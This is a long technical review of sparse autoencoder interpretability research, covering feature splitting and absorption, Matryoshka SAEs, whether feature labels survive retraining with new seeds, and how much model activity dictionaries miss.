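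This supports the claim that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. Showing directly that the largest one is also incomplete would require comparing it with a still larger one. But each increase in size that Leask and colleagues tested brought novel features, with no sign that these would eventually run out. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and none of the very large dictionaries, such as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

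### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some features in the larger dictionaries were similar to several features in a smaller one, which splitting alone doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues suspected that the larger dictionary had combined the smaller one's features. Suppose a small dictionary has three features for colors and three for shapes, so that a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination of color and shape, and a blue square then activates only one. The penalty on active features favors the nine combined features, even if the model treats color and shape separately.

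To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used an average of four to rebuild each direction.

The best-known example is a feature that is active on references to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilt the feature's direction from parts that include "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The full list in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier post about the method, also includes astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. These parts make sense for Einstein, although electricity is an odd fit. Other decompositions are stranger. For example, the feature for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and cities in California.

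The researchers tested whether the parts are meaningful in general by giving GPT-4o-mini the labels of a feature's parts and asking which of five feature labels they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 random features, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of ordinary small dictionaries. Replacing each part with its closest match from such a dictionary, then retraining the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

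Meta-SAEs therefore support the claim that many features of a large dictionary can be decomposed. Together with the stitching results, this means that no dictionary size tested gave a complete set of indivisible features, because small dictionaries lacked some features and large ones contained composite features.

The evidence that these parts are the model's own building blocks is weaker. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. A commenter on the meta-SAE post pointed out that even an ideal dictionary might be compressible in this way if some loss was acceptable. Someone replied that the features of an ideal dictionary would have no shared structure for a meta-SAE to find. The post doesn't claim to have found the true atoms, and it allows that "Einstein" may be the more useful unit for some purposes, just as biologists study both cells and organisms.

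An experiment on city names shows that the parts have some effect on the model. When the researchers turned off GPT-2's Tokyo feature and turned on its Paris feature, the model put Tokyo in France and Europe, with French as its language and the euro as its currency. Swapping only some of the parts changed the language and currency but kept the city in Japan and Asia. In another version, however, the part that moved Tokyo to France represented the letters "-us". The experiment covered very few cities, and the researchers tried every combination of parts, so some of the successes may be luck.

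The label "References to Einstein" accurately describes when the Einstein feature activates. But someone who searches the labels for "Germany" won't find this feature, even though it carries some of the model's information about Germany. Strengthening the feature to make the model write about Einstein may also make it write more about Germany than intended.

### What happens to an old label

There are four main outcomes for a label when researchers move to a dictionary of another size:

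| What happens to the feature | Example | The old label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has a near-copy | A feature active on "with" has a similarity of 0.99 to one in a dictionary twice the size | Still true |
| It splits | A feature for "talk" gives way to seven, including one for the noun and one for phrases like "let's talk about" | Too broad for most of the new features |
| Narrower features absorb part of it | A feature for female words stops activating on "Lily" and "Sue" | Wrong at the edges |
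| It has no match | "Make sure" has a feature among 1,536 but none among 768 | Without a counterpart |

The last outcome usually affects people who move to a smaller dictionary. A larger dictionary has new features with no old label. When features combine, the old labels are again too broad. Neither "blue" nor "square" accurately describes a feature that is active only on blue squares, though a person could combine the two into a good label.

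A program can transfer labels with little computation by finding the old feature with the highest cosine similarity to each new one and copying its label as a first draft. In the comparison between dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features, this would provide drafts for at most 57% of the larger dictionary, and some of them would be too broad.

The method also can't detect absorption reliably. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, absorption left the general feature's direction correct and changed only the encoder, which determines when the feature is active. A researcher comparing directions would find a nearly perfect match and copy the old label, even though the feature was no longer active on some of the text the label describes. Detecting the change requires comparing the texts on which the two features are active, which takes more computing.

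Using a single published dictionary removes the need to transfer labels, but it doesn't prevent absorption. Absorption is most damaging to enumerative safety, because someone working through a list of labels would have no warning of the cases in which a feature fails to activate.

### Some splits are real

A larger dictionary may show more detail because the model contains that detail. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which predicted general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". Their largest had separate features for "the" in machine learning texts, which predicted "dataset" and "classifier", and in abstract algebra, which predicted "quotient" and "subgroup". These narrower features match differences in the model's next-word predictions, which suggests they are not mistakes.

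Chanin and colleagues also accept that splitting can be harmless. In one dictionary, the feature for words beginning with L had split into one for capital L and one for lowercase l. Anyone can identify both features and combine them when the difference doesn't matter.

This is a convincing defense of splitting but not of absorption. Both "begins with L" and "begins with a capital L" are useful to people. Nobody has shown that the model has a concept of "begins with S, except for *short*", and the experiment with feature 1085 indicates that it treats "short" like any other S word. The features also don't always form a neat hierarchy. Bricken and colleagues found that features could both split and merge from one dictionary to the next, so a label can't always pass from one parent to its children.

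### Choosing a size for the task

Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and using whichever suits the task, rather than giving up on them. A small dictionary may be enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a text is about chemistry, but someone studying a particular element may need a large one.

The advice is sensible, but their methods can't determine the right size in advance. When they used single features to classify texts from eight datasets, the best dictionary size varied by dataset, and larger dictionaries weren't consistently better. A small dictionary may also lack the feature that matters, and you can't tell this from its labels.

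People who label a dictionary for others don't know in advance what task it will be used for, but they could label several sizes, starting with the smallest. Gemma Scope 2 offers four sizes for selected layers. The smallest has only about 1% of the features in all four combined, so labeling it adds little to the work of labeling the largest.

Any single dictionary size is a compromise because, as a commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post observed, the same dictionary can split some concepts too finely and still be too small to include rarer ones. Bussmann and Leask tried to avoid this by combining the novel features from dictionaries of many sizes. The result, with about 40,000 features, had a lower reconstruction error than an ordinary dictionary with 98,304. But combined dictionaries activate far more features per token. One with 10,485 features used about 110 per token, compared with 44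 in an ordinary dictionary of 12,288, so a person would have more than twice as many labels to read for each token.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Another reply is to change the training so that general features have a reason to stay intact. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries that contain smaller ones, like Russian nesting dolls. The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through 14,336 and 30,720 to the full 65,536. Apart from a small term that revives inactive features, the loss is

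$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. The number of active features per token is fixed on average, so there is no separate penalty for it.

Suppose "begins with S" is one of the first 2,048 features and "short" is one of the last added. The activation for "short" is again the sum of two directions of length 1. The four smaller dictionaries lack the part specific to "short", so each has a squared error of 1 on this word if "begins with S" is active and 2 if it is inactive. Absorption would still mean one fewer active feature, but it would add 4 to the total squared error, while in an ordinary SAE it adds none.

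Bussmann and colleagues compared their method with ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. With 40 active features per token, the results were as follows:

| | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | 1 | about 1.5 |

The ordinary SAE here is a BatchTopK model, which works like TopK but lets the number of active features vary from token to token. The absorption rates come from a version of Chanin and colleagues' test that also counts partial absorption, so a rate of 0.49 doesn't mean the letter features were inactive on half the words.

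Losing two percentage points of explained variance to reduce absorption by 90% is a very good trade for anyone who relies on labels. Machine-written labels for Matryoshka features also scored about as well as labels for ordinary features. In a small model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka dictionary had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue", and its feature for female names still activated on both.

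*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) compared seven kinds of SAE on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five, including absorption, but were slightly worse at reconstruction. Their advantage grew with dictionary size, which is encouraging because larger dictionaries make absorption worse in ordinary SAEs.

Chanin (2026) casts doubt on part of this record in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of most of the measures in SAEBench. Two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs had done best turned out to be unreliable. Both test whether removing a few features erases one concept without affecting others. At some settings, SAEs scored lower on both measures the longer they trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin advises against using either measure to evaluate SAEs.

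The audit didn't cover the absorption measure, so the drop from 0.49 to 0.05 still stands, but Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption only on first letters. Researchers still use the same task to evaluate newer designs, including *Tree SAE* (2026), which tries to learn the hierarchy of features directly. Spelling is convenient to test because the right answers are known. A concept like deception has blurrier boundaries and fewer examples, so the spelling results don't establish how often its feature would fail to fire when it should.

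Matryoshka training also leaves some other problems unsolved. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says it greatly reduces absorption, splitting and composite features, but that redundant features still need to be removed and feature meanings made more stable. Researchers also have to choose how many nested levels to use. When Chanin compared Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in the number of levels, the differences on most measures couldn't be distinguished from random variation between training runs.

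The nested dictionaries in a Matryoshka SAE share their features, which is its most useful property for labeling. Feature 100 has the same direction and activations whether a researcher uses the first 2,048 features or all 65,536, so one label works at all five sizes. Volunteers could label the first 2,048, about 3% of the total, and have a usable general dictionary before anyone started on the rest. Labels carry over this way only within a single training run, and the method doesn't help with the ordinary dictionaries that people have already labeled.

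## Do labels survive retraining with another random seed?

Researchers may retrain a dictionary to use a better training method or to check someone else's result. Even if they keep the language model, the text and the dictionary size the same, the new dictionary can contain different features because training starts from different random weights. An old label carries over only if its feature has a counterpart in the new dictionary.

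The seed also matters to people who never retrain. If a feature appears in only one run out of a hundred, its label may describe an accident of that run instead of something the language model uses.

### Matching the features of two runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025; published at ICLR 2026), Paulo and Belrose measured how much the seed matters. In their main experiment, they trained TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

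The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one run may correspond to feature 20,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose matched features across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs two lists one to one to maximize total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. EleutherAI, where both researchers work, explains in an earlier post that this threshold excludes more than 99% of the features for which the encoder and decoder pairings disagree.

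By this test, two Pythia dictionaries shared 42% of their features. The earlier post reported 53%, so the figure may depend on training details. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30%.

Training more runs produced matches for some more features, but with nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The curve that best fit the unmatched share levels off above zero, which suggests that some features would remain unmatched however many runs the researchers added.

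Some unmatched features are still interpretable. One had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865 in a detection test. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about single characters inside longer words. Features that recurred in more runs had better label scores on average, but a good score doesn't show that a feature will recur.

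Paulo and Belrose also found that dictionaries trained with different seeds overlapped less when they were larger or had more active features per token, and more when they were trained for longer. ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared, so part of the disagreement in the literature comes from the type and size of SAE.

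Feature absorption doesn't seem to be the main reason seeds disagree. It gets worse with fewer active features and longer training, but both changes made the seeds agree more.

More training text also makes features more reproducible, even after reconstruction has nearly stopped improving. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features had a strict match in the large-sample dictionary after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final level with the small samples. A researcher who stops training when the reconstruction looks good may therefore label features that would have changed with more data.

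A shared seed can also make dictionaries look more alike. The Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection. Another group had matched features between neighboring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think its success probably depended on the shared seed.

### A reappearance rate for each feature

Comparing two runs shows how many features match but not which ones would match again in a third. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. They took one dictionary as the reference. For each of its features, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. A feature with a match in 76 of the 95 has an estimated reappearance probability of 76/95, or 0.8.

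On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs with other random seeds. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% must have reappeared in roughly 60% of the other runs, on average, to produce the overall figure of 75%.

Stable and unstable features tend to have different kinds of labels. Typical labels for stable features mention reflexive pronouns, the phrase "no longer", or words related to peace and calmness. Unstable features more often respond to pieces of words, such as "wr" or "Tro" at the start of a word. Among labels that scored well, 39% of those for unstable features contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable features and 32% of those for stable features.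 Given only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy on a test with 50 of each.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much stable and unstable features matter by setting them to zero. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers more than compensated by removing four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still hardly changed the reconstruction and only slightly worsened the language model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did far more damage.

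This is reassuring for someone who wants labels that explain most of what a model does on ordinary text, but less so for someone looking for rare dangers. A feature active once in a million tokens could be crucial on that token and still have almost no effect on an average over many texts.

Longer training didn't eliminate the unstable features. Their share fell early and then leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, ten times the usual training length in the study. The stable share kept growing, but more and more slowly.

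The type of SAE made a larger difference:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

ReLU is the best choice here if only label reuse matters, but it leaves considerably more of the activations unexplained. JumpReLU looks like a good compromise because it explains nearly as much as TopK with a similar number of active features, and has only about a third as many unstable features.

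The effect of dictionary size is less consistent than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of stable features fell from 68% to 51% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B but rose from 42% to 63% at layer 4 of a Pythia model. At layer 7 of the same Pythia model, the share of unstable features rose from 6% to 47%. A labeler can't assume that a stability figure from one layer applies to another.

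### Why 30% and 52% are hard to compare

The 30% and 52% figures measure survival across seeds differently. The 30% is the share of features that two particular dictionaries have in common, while the 52% is the share that recur in nearly all of 95 other runs. The figure from Gerasimov and colleagues most comparable to the 30% is their average of 75%, the chance that a randomly chosen feature has a match in one new run.

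The 30% and 75% figures could both be right, because the studies used different setups. The 30% comes from a model more than 60 times the size of GPT-2 and a dictionary eight times as large. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder rows to match, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose took activations from the output of a feedforward network, which is one component of a layer, while Gerasimov and colleagues used the layer's full output.

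Gerasimov and colleagues let several features match the same counterpart, while Paulo and Belrose allowed each counterpart only one partner. This difference matters little, because both teams also tried the other approach and got nearly the same matches.

The two studies overlap on one model size. In a 32,768-feature dictionary for a version of Pythia 160M, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 57% of features at layer 7 were stable. Each stable feature reappears in at least 95% of runs, so the average probability of reappearing, across all features, is at least 0.57 × 0.95, or 54%. Paulo and Belrose found 42% for a dictionary of that size. So model and dictionary size account for much of the gap, and the stricter test and the different activations may account for the rest.

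Some researchers now report several measures together. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best similarity, the share of features with any decoder match above 0.7, and the share that pass Paulo and Belrose's stricter test. This makes it easier to see whether two studies' results differ because of the features or only because the studies define a match differently.

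### Different directions in the same space

A feature can fail to reappear even though the new dictionary represents the same information. Suppose that three concepts correspond to the three axes of a space, and one SAE learns exactly those directions:

$$(1,0,0), \quad (0,1,0), \quad (0,0,1).$$

An SAE with another seed might learn these instead:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2).$$

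The new directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so they span the same three-dimensional space. But the cosine similarities between old and new directions are all 2/3 or −1/3. The highest is about 0.67, just under the threshold of 0.7, so the test finds no matches.

Both SAEs reconstruct the activation (1, 4, 1) perfectly. The first uses feature activations of 1, 4 and 1. The second uses 3, 3 and 0, because (2, 2, −1) + (−1, 2, 2) = (1, 4, 1). Both sets of activations add up to 6, so the L1 penalty is the same. For a TopK SAE that allows three active features, the loss on this activation would also be the same with either dictionary. The labels would differ, though, because each of the second SAE's features responds to a mixture of the first SAE's concepts.

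This is called basis ambiguity, since a set of directions that spans a space without redundancy is a basis. The ambiguity is limited because an SAE's feature activations can't be negative. To describe the first concept alone, (1, 0, 0), the second dictionary would need an activation of −1/3 on its second direction. Without negative activations, the closest it can get is (8, 2, 2)/9, with a squared error of 1/9. If texts often contain one concept without the others, this error pushes training toward the axes. The ambiguity is worst for concepts that usually occur together or that share a space with too few dimensions to keep them apart.

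Gerasimov and colleagues tested the second case with artificial data. They made 80 features that pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The individual directions of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found roughly the same plane.

The unstable features of GPT-2 show a similar pattern. Those from different runs lie in largely the same region, even though their individual directions don't match. But that region is fairly large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768 by the researchers' measure, compared with about 620 for the stable features. Basis ambiguity is therefore a plausible explanation for many unstable features, but the researchers don't claim that it explains them all.

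SAEs trained with different seeds can also disagree when they have more entries than they need. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained SAEs with 160 entries on artificial data that had only 80 true features. Each dictionary matched the true features closely, with an average similarity of 0.95, but two dictionaries agreed with each other at only 0.77. With spare entries, each run can learn different near-copies of the same feature. Too few entries also caused disagreement, because no run could represent every feature.

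More data may not help in either case. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries converge on the same features as the training data grows, but they assume that only one dictionary minimizes the loss, apart from the order of its entries. In the three-axis example, two dictionaries are equally good for some kinds of data, and a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't favor either one.

### When a concept is a curve

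Some concepts may not correspond to a fixed set of directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines concepts that vary continuously, including temperature, color and the day of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for these concepts lie on curved shapes called manifolds. The days of the week, for example, form a loop. Moving an activation along the curve from "Wednesday" toward "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

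An SAE can represent such a curve in two ways, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture and tiling. In capture, a small group of features spans the space that contains the whole curve, and the same features are active everywhere on it. In tiling, each feature covers only one stretch of the curve.

SAEs trained with different seeds can tile the same space with different features. One SAE might cover a circle with features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another uses 60°, 180° and 300°. Each feature is 60° from its nearest counterparts, so the best cosine similarity is 0.5. Both dictionaries are valid descriptions of the circle, but none of the labels written for the first would fit a feature in the second.

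The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained used many overlapping features for each curve, a pattern between capture and tiling that they call dilution. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features that respond to the last digit, and so are active once every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" could accurately describe one of these features without showing that the model arranges years along a curve.

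Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains the seed results others reported. It fits continuous concepts well, but it's less obvious how it would explain a seed-dependent feature for words that begin with "Tro", which has no clear scale to vary along.

The paper recommends interpreting groups of features together. Cosine similarity was poor at finding these groups because features that cover distant parts of the same curve can point in very different directions. Grouping features by whether they tend to be active together, or tend not to be, worked better on a small test with days, colors and temperatures. This method also found a group that seems to represent how uncertain a scientific measurement is. A label such as "day of the week" for a whole group might survive retraining better than separate labels for its members, but someone would have to find the group again in each new dictionary.

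### How many labels would carry over

For the GPT-2 dictionary, the average reappearance probability gives a simple estimate. Of its 16,384 features,

$$16{,}384 \times 0.75 = 12{,}288$$

would have a match in a typical new run. The other 4,096 labels would have nowhere to go. A similar number of features in the new dictionary would have no old label, so someone would have to label about a quarter of it from scratch.

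If the researchers expect to retrain many times, it is safer to plan around the roughly 8,550 stable features, whose labels would carry over in nearly every run. About 1,600 labels on unstable features would almost never carry over. Whether the remaining 6,200 or so carry over depends on the run.

The estimate is much worse for the Llama dictionary. With 30% overlap, about 39,000 of its 131,000 labels would carry over. Copying those would still save some work, but the researchers would have to replace the other 92,000.

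These numbers count matching directions, but a match doesn't guarantee that the old label is right. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Two features can also point the same way but be active on different text, as absorption shows.

Song and colleagues matched the features of two TopK dictionaries for Pythia 160M, had a language model label the two features in each pair separately, and had another model rate how similar the labels were in meaning.

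| Cosine similarity of the pair | Number of pairs | Similarity of labels (1 to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11 to 0.19 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.19 to 0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58 to 1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

About 83% of the pairs fall in the last row, where the labels usually agree. This supports copying labels, but each rating is an average over only 20 pairs. The last row also covers a wide range, so labels may agree less often for a pair at 0.7 than for one at 0.95.

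Features matched below the threshold can respond to very different things. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, a feature for medical words was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code. In their example with a similarity of 0.8 or above, both features responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs, as in "larger than".

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared when matched features are active. For stable features in a small Pythia model, the typical correlation between a feature and its match was 0.90, while the second-best match was essentially uncorrelated. This is strong evidence that the old label would describe the new feature's activity. As Lim and colleagues point out, showing that both features also have the same effect on the model would require an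 intervention.

The estimates may also be somewhat optimistic. All three studies of reappearance kept the training text in the same order for every seed, and Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes the dictionaries easier to match. In practice, a researcher who retrains an SAE may also change the text or its order.

A feature that reappears with every seed could still be a product of the training loss. If the loss favors a combined "blue square" feature over separate features for color and shape, it may do so with every seed. Stability is better for ruling features out than for confirming them. On a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, most of the stable features disappeared even though many of the labels still scored well. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore recommend using stability as a filter alongside label scores.

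### Training dictionaries that agree

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should make consistency between runs a standard goal, along with reconstruction and sparsity, partly to reduce the work of labeling. If features don't recur, people have to identify and label them again after every training run, whereas they can gradually improve the labels of features that do recur. Consistency also matters when a company publishes labels for an SAE it trained on private data, because outsiders can't examine the data.

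The researchers matched features one-to-one between dictionaries trained with different seeds and measured the average cosine similarity of the pairs. TopK dictionaries for Pythia 160M reached about 0.80 after the researchers chose the training settings that gave the most consistent features. They take this as evidence that seed dependence is avoidable.

Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU, while the other two teams found the opposite. Many of the features in Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries were rarely active, and rare features tend to be less consistent. In their TopK dictionary, the average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common. So the ranking may depend on how well the researchers trained each type, and a single study isn't enough to choose between them.

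Some critics reply that an approximate description can be useful without being reproducible. Song and colleagues accept this for exploration but not for claims about safety or causes. That distinction seems reasonable, since enumerative safety relies on the dictionary itself and debugging doesn't.

Another remedy is to combine several runs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, averaged the reconstructions of SAEs trained from different seeds. They also trained SAEs one after another, each to reconstruct the error left by the earlier ones. Their combined dictionaries reconstructed activations better than a single SAE with the same total number of features, and were more stable.

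Averaging the reconstructions of several SAEs leaves more features to label, because it amounts to joining their dictionaries end to end. Two of Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries would give 65,536 entries, and about 13,800 would be near-copies of others. That leaves nearly 52,000 different features to label, compared with 32,768 for one run.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several GPT-2 dictionaries, removed near-copies, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often as a new dictionary. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features. Its labels scored slightly better (0.85 compared with 0.82), but the dictionary did slightly worse on two tests of whether removing features has a targeted effect.

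For labeling, this is the most attractive remedy, because people would work on features that are likely to last. It still requires training several SAEs, though a modest number was enough. The further training also made some of the selected features less stable again, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. Selecting features by how often they reappear could also discard a rare feature that matters for safety.

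A third approach restricts which directions an SAE can learn. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) required each direction to be within a small deviation of a weighted average of real activations. Using every activation was impractical, so they grouped the data into 32,000 clusters and averaged the cluster centers instead. On DINOv2, an image model, the average similarity between runs was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

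That is a very large improvement, but the published code starts each direction at one of the cluster centers, so if the runs share those centers, they may agree partly because they start from the same place. Gerasimov and colleagues also couldn't get competitive reconstruction when they tried the method on text. They tried another loss that gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little. It reduced instability but made reconstruction much worse.

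### Predicting stability from one run

Labelers who already have a dictionary may not want to train several more just to find out which features are stable. Lim and colleagues tried to predict this from measurements on a single run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia 70M from three seeds, then fitted a simple classifier to six statistics:

- how often the feature is active
- how strongly it is active on average
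- how close its direction is to its ten nearest neighbors in the dictionary ("neighbor crowding")
- how much the reconstruction error grows without it
- the size of its encoder weights
- its encoder bias

The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869, so it ranks a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. Frequency alone gave 0.610, so labeling the most frequently active features first would be a poor strategy. Neighbor crowding alone gave 0.816, and it takes little compute because it depends only on the decoder directions.

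Features in crowded parts of the dictionary were more likely to be stable. The researchers had expected the opposite, that crowding would let runs learn more varied directions, as in the three-axis example. They suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every run has to represent. Their activation test supports the view that the matches between runs are real, but it covered only stable features, so basis ambiguity could still explain many of the unstable ones.

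The classifier also worked on other models without being retrained. It scored about 0.85 on Pythia 160M and 0.82 on Pythia 410M, close to what classifiers trained on those models achieved. On GPT-2 it scored 0.77 with the six statistics rescaled to fit the new model, but only 0.41, worse than guessing, without rescaling. It also did much worse when trained on an early stage of SAE training and applied to a later one.

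Someone with a new dictionary could label its features in order of predicted stability. This would save little work over picking features at random in Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 dictionaries, where only 10% of features were unstable. In the large Pythia dictionary, where 47% were unstable, a good ranking could save a lot of work.

The test was also easier than the labeler's real task because Lim and colleagues left out features that matched in only some of the other runs and features that were active fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens. The ranking may be less reliable for both groups, and a rare but dangerous concept would probably be in the second.

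For a dictionary that many people will use, training a second one from another seed is a more direct check. Matching features one to one can take a lot of time and memory. EleutherAI needed eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory to pair two dictionaries of 131,000 features. Finding each feature's nearest neighbor takes much less computing and gives nearly the same matches. Gemma Scope 2 already includes dictionaries trained from extra seeds for one combination of settings, so labelers who choose that combination can check for matches before writing labels.

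## How much of a model's activity the features leave out

Even if every feature in a dictionary had an accurate label and reappeared in every training run, the labels could still miss something important, because an SAE doesn't capture everything in a model's activations. It can fall short in three ways:

- **Missing features:** the language model uses a concept, but no entry in the dictionary stands for it.
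- **Reconstruction error:** the SAE's output differs from the original activation.
- **Substitution loss:** the language model predicts text less accurately when researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction and let the later layers continue from there.

These problems don't always occur together. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary without a feature for New York City could still represent the city by activating "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together. The reconstruction might then be good, even though someone searching the labels wouldn't find one for the city. A small reconstruction error can also cause a large substitution loss if later layers depend on the missing part.

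### Concepts without a feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues checked whether their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for each member of a familiar group, such as the boroughs of London. For each member, they gave the model a prompt ending in its name, took the five most active features on the last token, and had Claude label them. A person then judged whether any label specifically indicated that member. Claude could list every London borough, but even the dictionary with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the check would miss a feature that ranked sixth or lower or had a bad label.

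Whether a concept had a feature depended mainly on how often the concept appeared in text. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept that appeared about once in every $M$ words, where $M$ is the number of its features that ever activate. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million such features, because the other 65% never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion working features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If the rule also holds for Gemma 3, the largest Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, with 1 million features, would lack most concepts that appear much less than once in a million tokens.

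As a different check in the same year, Gao and colleagues collected 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, and looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer to each. They found that larger dictionaries generally did better, but acknowledged that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. The test also can't reveal that a concept is missing from the dictionary if nobody thought to include a task for it.

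With artificial data, researchers know every true feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. They gave each SAE 3,200 dictionary entries and 20 active features. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the true features, and the other three, including Matryoshka and JumpReLU, found 7% to 9%. Almost all the features the SAEs found were among the most common.

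Real features aren't independent random directions, so these percentages may not apply to language models. But the experiment shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance without finding most of the features. Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on real activations while forcing every direction to stay close to its random starting point. These dictionaries explained only about 6% less variance than unrestricted ones of the same type.

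### How 99% explained variance can hide a failure

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 10 or −10 and reflects the formatting of the text. The second is 1 or −1, which later layers turn into an answer of "yes" or "no". All four combinations are equally common, so the average activation is (0, 0), and always guessing that average gives a squared error of 10² + 1² = 101.

An SAE that reconstructs the first number perfectly but always returns 0 for the second has a squared error of 1. It therefore explains

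$$1 - \frac{1}{101} \approx 99\%$$

of the variance. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 95% when it has the original activation. With the reconstruction it can only guess, so the probability falls to 50%. The cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, rises from 0.05 to 0.69. Perfect labels for this SAE's features would describe the formatting and say nothing about the answer.

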